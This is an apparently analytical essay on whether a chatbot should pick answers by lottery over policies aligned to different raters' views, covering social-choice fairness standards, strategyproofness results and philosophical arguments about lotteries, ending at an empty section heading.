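The guaranteed share is what Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) call unanimous fair share in *Fair mixing*. For one person among n, it is only 1/n.

Giving every rater an equal chance of being drawn doesn't ensure proportional probabilities. The lottery proportional to Borda scores can also start by drawing a rater uniformly at random, but it gives B 23% instead of 35%.

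### The standards in the job-search example

The table applies the last four standards to several lotteries. The floor is each rater's expected utility if the system chose A, B or C (wait for an offer) with equal probability. The Nash rule picks the lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's expected utilities.

| u | Lottery | Chances of A, B, C | Utility for supporters of A, B, C | Guaranteed shares | Core | Floor | Same answer for all |
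|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Random dictatorship | 45%, 35%, 20% | 0.51, 0.41, 0.34 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.3 | Nash rule | 42%, 25%, 33% | 0.52, 0.35, 0.46 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.3 | Equal odds | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.43, 0.43, 0.43 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | C for certain | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.30, 0.30, 1.00 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | Random dictatorship | 45%, 35%, 20% | 0.61, 0.51, 0.56 | Yes | No | No | No |
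| 0.8 | Nash rule (C for certain) | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.80, 0.80, 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Choosing C with certainty passes all four tests when the compromise is good, but the standards conflict when it is poor. If u is below one half, equal odds is the only lottery that keeps everyone at or above the floor, because any other lottery makes somebody worse off. But at u = 0.3, equal odds gives A's supporters an expected 0.43, less than their guaranteed 0.45, so no lottery can satisfy both standards.

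The floor also doesn't depend on how many users support each answer. Equal odds would still be the only acceptable lottery if A had 90 supporters and the other two answers had five each.

Random dictatorship always delivers the guaranteed shares, but it is in the core only if u is below one half. Above one half, everyone gains if one percentage point of probability moves from A to C and another from B to C. Choosing C with certainty is in the core whenever u is at least 0.45; below that, A's supporters would do better by putting their own 45% of the probability on A.

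A provider that has only rankings doesn't know u, so it can't tell which lottery is in the core. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) proves that any rule based on rankings of m options will sometimes choose a lottery that a group could improve on by a factor of about log₂(m)/8 or more. This factor is only about 1.25 for a thousand options, but it grows slowly as options are added.

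Alamdari and colleagues use the proportional veto core, a standard that requires only each person's ranking of the policies. It lets a group rule out a share of the possible policies proportional to its share of the people.

### When raters approve several answers

Raters often find two or three answers equally acceptable. In the simplest model, each rater approves of some answers and disapproves of the rest, and their utility is the probability of getting an answer they approve of. Suppose five raters judge four answers.

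| Rater | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | W |
| 2 | W and Y |
| 3 | W and Z |
| 4 | X and Y |
| 5 | X and Z |

The conditional utilitarian rule adapts random dictatorship to this setting. It draws a rater and picks whichever of their approved answers has the most approvals overall, splitting ties evenly. Here it gives W 60%, X 20%, and Y and Z 10% each. Aziz and colleagues prove that the rule is strategyproof and gives every group of like-minded raters its share. It is also easier to compute than random serial dictatorship and never produces less total utility.

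But it wastes some probability. Choosing W 70% of the time and X 30% would raise rater 1's utility from 0.6 to 0.7 and leave the other four raters' utilities unchanged. It also does little for people who agree only in part. Raters 4 and 5 both approve X and make up 40% of the raters, yet each gets an approved answer only 30% of the time. Aziz and colleagues propose a stronger standard, average fair share, which requires any group whose members all approve some answer to have an average utility at least equal to the group's share of all raters. The Nash rule always meets this standard, and here it gives W 60% and X 40%.

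The Nash rule isn't strategyproof. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, report that with at least six raters and four answers, no efficient and strategyproof rule guarantees every rater a chance of getting an answer they approve. They found the proof, which works through 386 different sets of approvals, by computer search. If the rule must also treat all raters alike and all answers alike, the impossibility already holds with five raters, and the proof is short.

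Suppose rater 5 really approves W and X. If everyone is honest, X and Y have matching supporters, so the rule must make them equally likely. Rater 4 approves only X and Y, so both must have some probability. Rater 5 dislikes Y, so they get an approved answer less than 100% of the time.

Now suppose rater 5 lies and reports X and Z, as in the table. Y and Z then have matching supporters, so the rule gives them equal probability. If that probability were above zero, moving Y's share to W and Z's share to X would help rater 1 and hurt nobody. An efficient rule must therefore give all the probability to W and X, the two answers rater 5 really wants, so rater 5 benefits from lying.

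A provider has to give something up, and choosing the conditional utilitarian rule means giving up efficiency. The bound in *Fair mixing* implies that with 100 raters, no other lottery could give every rater more than about 1.9 times as much utility as this rule does. With 1,000 raters, the limit is about 3.7 times.

Raters can gain by lying under the Nash rule. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) proves that a lie can at most double a rater's utility, and that no rule satisfying average fair share has a lower limit. In the example, rater 5's lie raises their chance of an approved answer from 87% to 100%. Several other fair rules have no fixed limit, because the possible gain grows with the number of raters or answers. In the paper's simulations, some rater could gain by lying under the Nash rule in almost every case, but never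 by much. The doubling limit also holds when raters report degrees of preference, so it would apply to the job-search example with u included.

The conflict extends beyond yes-or-no judgments. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) proves a similar impossibility for people who each have an ideal division among three options and dislike a result more the further it is from that ideal.

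### A text generator in the core

Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply the Nash rule to text. Their aim is to write a statement for a group whose members have given their opinions in their own words. The method has four steps:

1. Represent each participant by a policy, for example a language model prompted with that person's opinion.
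2. Build a tree of possible statements, in which each branch adds another token.
3. Let a participant's utility for a finished statement be the probability that their policy would write it, and find the lottery over statements that maximizes the product of expected utilities.
4. Turn the lottery into a policy. At each point in the text, the chance of a given next token is the probability of all the statements that continue with it, divided by the probability of all the statements still possible.

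This policy produces each statement exactly as often as the lottery requires, so it is in the core too. Blair and Larson checked this with simulated participants and a small tree of 81 statements, searching for groups that could do better with their own share of the probability. They found none under the Nash lottery, however polarized the participants were. Groups could improve on both the statement with the highest total utility and a uniform choice among statements, and their possible gains grew with polarization.

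The Nash lottery doesn't have to randomize. In an example about energy, one participant wants solar power and the other wants nuclear. Both participants' policies give the highest probability to a statement about investing in clean energy "with a diverse portfolio", so the lottery selects it every time.

The guarantee is only as good as its measure of utility, which is the probability a participant's policy gives to a statement. Blair and Larson compared model probabilities, adjusted for length, with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. The correlation was positive but "still somewhat low". The core result uses unadjusted probabilities, which also tend to be lower for longer statements. If a policy gives each token a probability of 0.7, a five-token statement has a utility of 0.17 and a 20-token statement less than 0.001, even if the participant agrees with both equally.

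The full tree is far too large for ordinary replies, so the method has to use a selection of statements. No group can then improve on the lottery by using the selected statements, but the selection may omit the ones everyone would have liked best. Blair and Larson recommend using the results to inform discussion rather than to make binding decisions.

### Proportional shares from a fixed rule

A provider can also aim for proportional shares without a random draw. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study systems that repeatedly rank items by a weighted sum of their features. They seek a single set of weights under which, for example, a group with 40% of the population agrees with at least 40% of the pairwise comparisons in the long run.

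Averaging everyone's weights can fail a minority completely. If 60% of people want candid responses ranked highest and 40% want the opposite, the average still favours candour, and the minority disagrees with every comparison. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each person's weights as a direction and choose the direction with the smallest average squared angle to all of them. They prove that this angular mean gives every group its share, provided the items' features are spread symmetrically in all directions.

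In the candour example, the two groups' directions are 180 degrees apart. The angular mean is 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 from the minority's, so the majority agrees with 60% of its comparisons and the minority with 40%. But it gets this split by putting about three times as much weight on some unrelated feature, such as length, as on candour. If the groups care only about candour, the rule is close to a lottery that uses length as its source of chance. Unlike a per-query draw, it gives repeatable results, but neither group could justify them by anything it values.

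On three real datasets, people's weights were so similar that every rule tested easily gave each group its share. The angular mean did clearly better than ordinary averaging only among people selected for disagreeing more. There is also a proof that no fixed set of weights can guarantee proportional shares within every batch of items, although the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger.

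### Floors on individual harm

A group can receive its proportional share and still do badly. Suppose every query has two possible responses and some people are always in a 30% minority. Random dictatorship gives them their preferred response 30% of the time, while a coin toss would do so 50% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues count this as harm because they measure welfare relative to the coin toss.

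Harm-bounded alignment maximizes total utility without letting anyone's welfare fall below a chosen floor. A floor of zero means nobody does worse than under the coin toss, while a lower floor could let each person lose up to 5% of their best possible gain. The solution is the same as maximizing total utility with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the 2,387 raters in their chatbot data. Maximizing total utility, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship each left some raters worse off than a coin toss would have. This happened under random dictatorship even though it produced the least variation in welfare between raters, at least when they chose decisively. The floors removed the harm but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of raters whose preferences differed sharply from the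 rest accounted for the loss.

A floor at zero is demanding in a polarized population. If a 70% group and a 30% group want opposite responses to every query, and everyone cares equally about every query, only a coin toss leaves neither group below the floor. The minority then has as much influence as the majority. Someone who believes a group's size should matter will want a lower floor, but someone who thinks each person has a claim not to be harmed may not.

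Floors also create bad incentives. Because the method relies on how strongly people say they feel, raters have an incentive to exaggerate, which random dictatorship prevents. A provider could also raise its reported average by recruiting fewer raters who need protection, since removing one would benefit everyone else.

### Answers that affect only the user

All of these standards divide influence among raters, but users receive the answers. If users have the same views as the raters, in the same proportions, random dictatorship gives a user their favourite answer 36.5% of the time on average. A provider that knew each user's favourite answer could give it to them every time.

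If an answer affects only the person who asks, it isn't clear why other people should have a share in choosing it. Their ratings are useful mainly as evidence of what the user might want, and picking an answer at random is a poor way to use that evidence. A lottery's average utility across users is a weighted average of the average utilities of its possible answers, so the best single answer always does at least as well. The provider needs another reason to randomize, such as giving users who prefer a different answer a chance of getting it.

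Matching the policy to the user does even better if the provider guesses well. When u is 0.8, guessing right 84% of the time is at least as good as always answering C, even if every wrong guess is worthless. When u is 0.3, guessing right only 51% of the time is as good as always answering A.

The theory of fair shares was designed for problems such as dividing a public television station's broadcasting time among languages or types of programme, an example from *Fair mixing*. Viewers all share the same schedule, so more time for one group means less for another. Chatbot users don't face this trade-off, because one person's answer doesn't use up anyone else's.

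The shared model fits better when answers have wider effects. Advice about vaccination affects the people a user meets. A chatbot that answers political questions for millions of people may influence public opinion, so citizens who never use it also have a stake in its answers. Matching each user's views would leave these other people out. Many questions affect both the user and others. When to announce a resignation, for example, matters most to the person leaving, but colleagues have to cover the work. A provider could personalize the parts of a reply that concern only the user, such as its tone, and use collective weights for disputed public questions.

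Personalization has drawbacks, even for private questions. The system needs information about a user, perhaps from earlier conversations, to determine whether they value discretion over candour. In the job-search case, the user may want to hide this information, especially if the employer provides the chatbot. The system could reduce the risk by asking a short question at the time and not storing the reply.

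Matching can also reinforce bias. If a system has learned that people of a certain age or sex tend to prefer cautious advice, it may steer all of them towards caution, including those who would do better to speak up. Even an accurate match can keep people from hearing a good argument for another option. A random draw avoids these problems because it gives everyone the same odds.

### People missing from the pool

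Giving every rater an equal chance of being drawn leaves out people who aren't raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested harm floors on 2,387 people from a dataset of more than 3,000 raters in five countries, keeping only those who had given at least 20 responses. With equal weights, each of the 2,387 has a 0.04% chance of being drawn, while people in other countries and raters who gave fewer than 20 responses have none. The floors also protected only people whose preferences were in the data.

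Even a random pool of raters can miss small groups. A group that makes up 2% of users has a 13% chance of having nobody among 100 randomly chosen raters. Real pools are rarely random. Leaving out a group matters most when its members need something different from other users, as low-income students do in Siththaranjan and colleagues' college admissions example.

A provider could instead weight raters to match its users. If young workers make up 10% of raters but 30% of users, it could give each young rater three times the weight they would have in an equal draw. Raters would still have no reason to lie, as long as the provider fixed the weights in advance. But they would no longer have equal chances of being drawn, and the provider would have to decide which characteristics to adjust for. Age and country are easy to record, but they may have little to do with how people disagree about candour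 at work.

Weighting can't help a group with no raters. If a group that makes up 3% of users has only one rater, weighting raters to match the user population would let that person decide 3% of the answers, even if their views are unusual within the group.

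## Whether conflicting claims justify a lottery

Formal standards of fairness divide influence among raters on the assumption that each rater has some claim to it. The moral case for a lottery has to defend that assumption as well:

1. People who hold conflicting but reasonable views have equal claims on a system they share.
2. When a system can't meet all of several equal claims, it should give everyone who holds one an equal chance.
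3. No available answer would meet the claims better than a lottery does.
4. So the system should choose its answer by lottery.

Philosophers developed the argument that people with equal claims should get equal chances by considering how to allocate medicines, kidneys and school places. The argument is most convincing in those cases and is harder to apply to people's opinions about what a chatbot should answer.

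### From equal claims to equal chances

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, society should prefer whichever option has the higher weighted sum of individual utilities. Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 with a case like this one. Two people want the same thing, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. A planner can give it to the first person for certain or toss a coin for it. The expected total is 1 either way, so the two options are equally good on Harsanyi's theory. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. He therefore rejected the assumption that a society indifferent between two outcomes must also be indifferent between either outcome and a lottery over both.

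Diamond's case shows that a lottery can be the best way to break a tie. It doesn't show how much total utility a provider should give up for a fair chance. In the job-search example, with u at 0.3, always answering A (tell the employer now) gives the raters higher total utility than random dictatorship, so someone who accepts Diamond's objection could still choose A.

Groups of different sizes raise a further problem. John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined a supply of medicine that could save either five people or one. As Lawlor recounts the case in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, David needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. Taurek was inclined to toss a coin, giving all six a 50% chance, because none of the five stands to lose more than David does. He didn't claim that anyone has a duty to toss the coin. Lawlor replies that numbers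 do matter, and that always saving the most people and always tossing a coin aren't the only options.

In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) connects this debate to voting. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had argued that the rescuer should save the five, because the extra people in the larger group could reasonably reject a procedure in which their presence made no difference. Others proposed a lottery weighted by the number of people in each group.

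| Rule | Chance of saving the five | Chances of A, B and C in the job-search example |
|---|---|---|
| Every option has the same chance | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| The largest group wins | 100% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Every person has the same chance of deciding | 83% | 45%, 35%, 20% |

Supporters of each rule can say that it treats people equally, because "equal chances" is ambiguous. If each option has equal odds, everyone has the same chance of getting their favourite. Random dictatorship instead gives everyone the same chance of deciding, which makes A's supporters more than twice as likely as C's to get their favourite.

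Saunders prefers to give each voter an equal chance of deciding. In one example, three quarters of a society care mainly about cost and one quarter about beauty, and they face four decisions on matters such as street cleaning and tree planting. Majority rule gives all four decisions to the larger group. Coin tosses would give each group two on average, which Saunders also considers unfair because the larger group is three times the size of the smaller. Drawing a voter at random for each decision would give the smaller group one on average.

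### Two reasons for drawing lots

John Broome's paper *Fairness* (1990) explains why a chance matters even to someone who ends up with nothing. For Broome, a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires others to give it to them, perhaps because they need or deserve it. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, illustrate this with two patients who need the same kidney and are alike in every relevant way. On Broome's view, the patient who doesn't get the kidney still has a claim, and it is unfair simply to override it, whereas a utilitarian who has worked out who should get the kidney has no further reason to consider the other patient. A place in a lottery gives that patient "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the kidney.

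In Broome's theory, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people's claims have strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, the lottery that Jain and colleagues propose gives them chances of 60% and 40%. Broome argues that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim must deserve some chance. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that nobody can measure the strength of claims precisely enough. Sharadin answers that this doesn't affect Broome's account of what fairness requires. A provider would still need numbers for the strengths, and one that gives every rater the same weight in effect assumes that a manager's claim is as strong as a job seeker's.

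Broome's idea of fairness is also purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his remark that fairness is perfect if all the candidates get the same quantity of the good, even if they get "none at all". So a fair lottery might still be the wrong choice if another option would satisfy people's claims much better.

Peter Stone instead defends lotteries because they settle a question without using any reasons, so bad reasons can't influence the result. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, he calls this the sanitizing effect and argues that the usual appeals to fairness, to incentives and to indeterminacy (cases in which reasons don't settle the choice) all depend on it. But a lottery excludes good reasons too. According to the review of *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone's test is whether the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones. In *Lotteries,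 Justice and Probability* (Stone, 2009), he adds that fair treatment depends on the allocator's intentions and can't be judged from who gets the good.

Broome and Stone would therefore support different lotteries. Suppose a provider has no biases and knows the exact strength of everyone's claim. Under Broome's theory, it should still draw lots, with better chances for stronger claims. On Stone's account, it should act on what it knows and draw lots, with equal chances, only between options that its good reasons leave tied. Unequal weights bring reasons back into the decision, so the provider would have to show that bias hadn't affected them.

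Stone's account may also support using the lottery to select raters instead of answers. Suppose a provider sells its chatbot to employers and might favour A for commercial reasons. Drawing the answer at random blocks that influence, but also discards any evidence that B (wait until resigning) serves users better. Selecting raters and assigning their items by lot would limit the provider's influence while still using what the raters know. In Liu and colleagues' driving experiment, taking half the assignments out of the collector's control had this effect.

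*The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) combines the two grounds in defending lotteries for school places, such as those introduced in Brighton and Hove, England. Saunders argues that a lottery gives people with equal claims an equal chance and, unlike an auction, excludes unjust influences. He adds that a deliberately constructed lottery can be better than a "natural" one that might be biased. Ordinary sampling from a single model is a natural lottery in this sense, since it is random but favours the views that the model expresses by default.

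Jain and colleagues also argue for randomizing because claims are uncertain. A system that always picks the highest score repeats its mistakes about the same people, and if many organizations use similar systems, those people lose everywhere. They report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor for automated hiring. Chatbots could have a similar effect. If three providers all answered C (wait for an offer), B's supporters would never see their answer. If each provider chose its answer by a separate lottery, a user who asked all three would probably see B at least once.

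The losers may still ask for a justification. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough. It must also be true that the losers could easily have won. This is plausible for a view with a weight of 35%, but less so for one with a weight of 1%.

### Whether a view is a claim

A patient who loses a lottery for a kidney misses out on something they need, but it is less clear what a rater loses when a chatbot gives a stranger advice the rater considers wrong.

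Someone who will use the answer, or live with its effects, has an interest in it, and interests can support claims. But a rater who supports A because they think candour is the right advice for everybody isn't claiming anything for themselves. If they are mistaken, their reason for supporting A disappears. Giving users a 45% chance of receiving A therefore doesn't partly satisfy a claim held by this rater, who will think the other 55% of users are getting bad advice.

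If ratings are judgments about the right answer, a provider should treat them as evidence, and a lottery is a poor way to use evidence. Suppose 100 raters disagree about whether the law allows an employer to dismiss someone for looking for another job, and 70 of them are right. Random dictatorship gives 30% of users the wrong answer, even though the 30 mistaken raters have no claim to have their mistake repeated.

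The first premise is more plausible if what people claim is a say in the decision. Saunders argues that democracy requires respecting each person's agency equally, which is different from satisfying everybody equally. A group that has to act together may owe its members an equal say even if some of them are wrong. But Saunders is discussing people who make decisions for their own group. Paid raters and strangers who use a chatbot may not form such a group, and users can ignore its advice, unlike citizens who are bound by laws.

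Someone must also decide which views are reasonable. Estlund (2008) argues in *Democratic Authority* that a political justification must be acceptable to many people whose views are false, but not to people who believe their own race should rule others. He warns that knowing the right answer doesn't give someone the right to rule. A provider therefore can't settle a moral dispute just by announcing that its experts know best. But Estlund doesn't think every acceptable view should get a turn instead.

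### A fair procedure that ignores who is right

Estlund thinks we should expect more than fairness from a decision procedure. If we wanted only fairness, he argues, we could flip a coin. That would cost less than an election, and everyone's influence over the result would be equal, at zero. Yet we wouldn't accept laws made this way. Estlund suggests we want a procedure to take account of people's views partly because we expect those views to be better than random.

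He describes procedural fairness as something people fall back on when better methods aren't available. If everybody agrees on the right decision, they can carry it out. If they disagree but agree on who the experts are, they can ask the experts. Without agreed experts, they might still agree on a good way to find out, as when hikers send scouts before deciding whether to cross an island. If that fails too, they need a procedure whose sole merit is fairness. Chatbot providers can often stop before this last step, because many questions have sources to check, specialists to consult or outcomes to measure.

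Random dictatorship does better than a coin toss between the answers because it uses people's views. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund describes a version he calls Queen for a Day, in which a randomly chosen voter makes each decision. If most voters are better than chance, so is this procedure, but majority rule may be better still. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently between two options and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. The table assumes that each voter is right 55% of the time.

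| Procedure | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| One randomly chosen voter | 55% |
| Majority of 101 voters | 84% |
| Majority of 1,001 voters | 99.9% |

Estlund doubts that real votes meet the theorem's conditions, so he doesn't rely on it to reject Queen for a Day. Raters who follow the same instructions and read the same news may not be independent either. He knows of no strong moral argument for preferring ordinary voting to Queen for a Day, and thinks the choice depends on which produces better decisions. Queen for a Day would sometimes let one of a few evil voters decide, and sometimes one of a few unusually wise voters.

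### Lottery voting

In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar (1984) proposed electing legislators by drawing one ballot at random in each district. A candidate with 60% of the votes would have a 60% chance of winning. Over many districts, luck would largely even out, so the legislature would roughly reflect the whole electorate, including minorities that currently lose in every district. Amar suggested excluding candidates with less than about 1% of the vote, to keep people from voting for themselves in the hope of winning.

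Amar opposed using the same method to choose a governor, because one person can't represent a cross-section of the public. If 2% of people vote for eccentrics, one eccentric among 50 legislators does little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse the state. He also wanted legislators to decide bills by majority vote, partly because the losers of a lottery could bring back the same bill the next day.

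When a policy is drawn at random for each query, the luck of the draw evens out over a million queries, much as it does over many districts in Amar's elections. But his legislators would then meet, debate and pass one set of laws. Each policy in an ensemble answers alone, so for the user who receives the answer, it is more like a governor than one of 50 legislators. Amar's argument better supports having a provider choose a panel of raters by lot, who then discuss and vote on a single policy.

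Saunders goes further than Amar and defends using lotteries to make some group decisions directly. Suppose five people always outvote the same three. Over eight decisions, majority rule gives each of the five eight wins and the other three none, for a total of 40. If the groups won in proportion to their size, each of the five would win five times and each of the three would win three times. The total would fall to 34, but everyone would win some decisions. Lottery voting produces these shares on average.

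One objection is that a lottery doesn't respect the outcome of a debate. If discussion turns an even split into 75–25, the less persuasive side still has a 25% chance of winning. Saunders replies that majority rule has a similar fault. If discussion turns a 90–10 split into 60–40, the minority has been more persuasive but still has no chance of winning. Under a lottery, every extra supporter improves a side's chances, so both sides have a reason to keep trying to persuade people.

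Saunders defends lotteries only for conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible and a minority knows in advance that it would keep losing. He doesn't recommend them for purely factual disputes, and thinks majority rule is probably better when majorities shift from issue to issue. Courts could remove options that violate people's rights before the draw, and a community could require options to have a minimum level of support, such as 10%, to enter it. A provider could apply similar filters to its ensemble, but a minimum would exclude the smallest minorities, which are the most likely to lose every vote.

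### Moral uncertainty within one person

Similarly, a person who is unsure which moral theory is true could act on each theory with a probability equal to their confidence in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a variant in a 2009 blog post, imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its credibility. The delegates bargain as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so even delegates with a 51% majority can't ignore the others. But the option with the most votes then wins for certain, which avoids the drawbacks of actually randomizing.

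The main objection to the proposal is that it lowers the chance of acting rightly. Suppose someone is 60% confident that they should break a promise to help a stranger, and 40% confident that they should keep it. If they follow the more credible view, they have a 60% chance of acting rightly. If they pick a view at random in proportion to their confidence, the chance falls to 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The draw also ignores how much is at stake, since the options might differ little under one theory while one of them is a terrible wrong under another.

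Fairness can't justify this loss, because a theory, unlike a patient, has no claims. A provider that uses ratings only as evidence of the right answer is in the same position as this person. It can justify a less accurate procedure only if the raters have claims.

### Alternatives to a lottery

Even if people have equal claims, the provider may be able to meet them better without a lottery. If everyone finds C almost as good as their favourite, choosing C satisfies them more than the draw would. But a middle option can also satisfy nobody, as in Saunders's example of a project that needs either a large budget or none. Each side might then prefer a chance of getting everything it wants. Saunders concedes that lotteries can discourage compromise, because a group that might win everything has less reason to accept half.

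Sharadin distinguishes divisible goods, which claimants can share, from indivisible ones, and Broome's lottery is meant for the indivisible ones. A written answer is partly divisible because it can present both the case for telling the employer now and the case for waiting. If raters have a claim to have their views heard, one such answer satisfies that claim for everyone, whereas a lottery leaves B's supporters unheard 65% of the time.

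Raters could also discuss the question before they vote. Saunders proposes lotteries only as a last resort, after people have run out of things to say or time to discuss them.

Majority rule satisfies more people on any one question with two options, and those who lose have less to complain about if they win on other questions. A provider could check whether they do by counting how often each rater loses. The few outliers in Wojtowicz and colleagues' chatbot data would have some grounds to complain.

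The groups could also take turns, which would guarantee their shares. Saunders thinks this is impractical in politics because groups change and each would try to make important decisions fall on its own turn. A provider with a fixed ensemble would find rotation easier, as long as users couldn't predict the order.

Declining to take a side is perfectly fair by Broome's comparative standard, since all the competing claims go equally unsatisfied. But it doesn't help the user, and it isn't always possible. If an assistant managing someone's email refuses to decide whether to tell their employer, the employer doesn't find out, just as if the assistant had decided to wait.

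### Taste, fact and contested values

When people differ in taste and the answer affects only the user, the provider should let the user choose. A lottery makes more sense when several people share the result. Saunders gives the example of friends choosing a restaurant, where the stakes are low and people trust each other. A chatbot that makes this choice for a group could reasonably pick one member's favourite at random.

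In factual disputes, the argument for a lottery fails at the first premise, because nobody has a claim to have the chatbot repeat a false belief. If the evidence is unclear, the chatbot can state the uncertainty. Giving 70% of users one confident answer and 30% the opposite would hide that uncertainty from all of them.

Disputes about values are harder to classify. Saunders believes that questions of justice have right and wrong answers, but that reasons sometimes leave a range of acceptable decisions. He suggests that a society might reasonably keep the death penalty for homicide but not for shoplifting. Within such a range, a lottery is defensible if the decision affects many people, the system has to act on one view, there is no good compromise, and the same minority would otherwise keep losing.

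Few questions that people ask a chatbot meet all these conditions. In the job-search example, evidence can show how employers tend to react to early notice, and users can decide how much risk to take. That leaves the moral question of what employees owe the people they work with, and a chatbot can explain both sides in a few sentences.

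## Whether a fresh draw for every query is acceptable

Even if a lottery is the right way to settle some question, the provider could draw one policy and use it for everybody instead of drawing again for every query. In the job-search example, a single draw would give A (tell the employer now), B (wait until resigning) and C (wait for an offer) the same chances as a fresh draw each time, so the argument from equal claims supports both methods equally. But fresh draws give different answers to users with the same question, and sometimes to the same user on different days.

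### Like cases and the luck of the judge

With fresh draws, two people who ask the job-search question get different answers 63.5% of the time. In 31.5% of cases, one hears "tell them now" and the other "wait until you resign". This conflicts with the principle that like cases should be treated alike.

Courts that assign cases to judges at random offer a real-world comparison. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, studied US asylum cases, which a clerk randomly assigns to an asylum officer or an immigration judge. Their data included 133,000 decisions by 884 officers and 140,000 by 225 judges. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. If those two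 judges received similar cases, at least 83% of the applicants would have won before one and lost before the other.

Applicants with equally strong claims had similar odds before the clerk assigned their cases, but Ramji-Nogales and colleagues still found the disparities troubling. They argue that consistency is fair to the parties, lets people predict results and settle disputes without a trial, and keeps an official's personal preferences from deciding someone's liberty. Equal odds before assignment provide some fairness, but they don't make results predictable or reduce the role of personal preference.

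The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect because an asylum decision is binding and can be a matter of life and death, whereas a user can ignore advice or look for more. The law also sets a test for asylum, so when two judges would decide most cases differently, at least one of them must often be wrong, while disputed advice may have several acceptable answers. But an asylum system needs many judges because no single person could hear every case. One model can answer everybody, so in this respect a chatbot provider has less excuse for leaving answers to chance.

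Uniformity also has drawbacks. In *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the immigration law expert Stephen Legomsky responds to the asylum findings by cautioning against drastic remedies. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues themselves prefer better training and more independent appeals to quotas for grant rates. A rule that made every judge as harsh as the harshest would treat like cases alike without helping any applicant. Similarly, users of a chatbot that always gives the same poor advice would be better off with some variation.

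### Why an answer is not a scarce good

Jain and colleagues can more easily answer the objection that like cases should be treated alike, because their argument for lotteries starts from competing claims to kidneys and jobs. A hospital with one kidney for two identical patients has to treat them differently or give it to neither.

Jain and colleagues suggest giving some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and holding a lottery among those near the cut-off, rather than among everyone. They suggest this because the philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it would be very unfair if someone with a very weak claim won a lottery against someone with a very strong one.

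They tested several versions on Swiss data about unemployed people, using models that predicted who would stay out of work for at least a year. The aim was to help a quarter of the people. In one version, they trained 11 models on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 placed in the top quarter got help automatically. The others entered a lottery, with better odds if more of the models had placed them there. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, and the share of all places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

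The lottery had so little downside because the people in it had similar prospects, as far as anyone could tell. But disagreement between policies aligned to different views doesn't show that their answers are about equally good for the user, and one answer might be much worse.

Answers aren't scarce, so a provider needs some other reason to treat two people with the same question differently. Jain and colleagues similarly reject randomization in criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant separately instead of comparing defendants with one another. Most questions to a chatbot are like this, since the right answer for one user doesn't depend on how strong another user's claim is.

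Raters compete for limited influence over the answers, but a provider can divide that influence by offering a compromise or presenting several views in one reply, without giving different users different advice.

### Giving a reason for the answer

An answer from a policy chosen by lot can still come with reasons. If the draw picks the policy that favours A, the reply can include the reason that early notice gives colleagues time to plan. But if the user asks why the system recommended A over B, the honest answer is that the draw happened to pick the policy that favours A.

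Judges have got into trouble for deciding cases by chance. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) describes a New York judge who tossed a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day sentence. His critics objected to how he made the decision, not to the decision itself. Michigan's supreme court reprimanded a judge for tossing a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas.

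The law also requires reasons for some decisions. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US credit law, which requires lenders to justify refusing a loan. A bank may find this harder if an equally accurate model would have approved the same application.

The provider could instead justify the procedure by saying that thoughtful people disagree, so the system gives each view some of the time. That may satisfy someone who asked for a story, but not someone deciding what to say to their manager, who needs to know the reasons for and against each option. The system could add that other policies would advise waiting, and explain why. This largely meets the objection, but the user then has all the main views, and the draw decides only which one comes first.

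A conventional chatbot can't fully explain its answers either, since its default views depend on raters and training choices that users never see. But its developers can say why they preferred one policy to the alternatives, and critics can challenge those reasons. Developers who use a draw can defend every policy in the ensemble as acceptable, but they can't justify using one rather than another for a particular query.

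### Consent and disclosure

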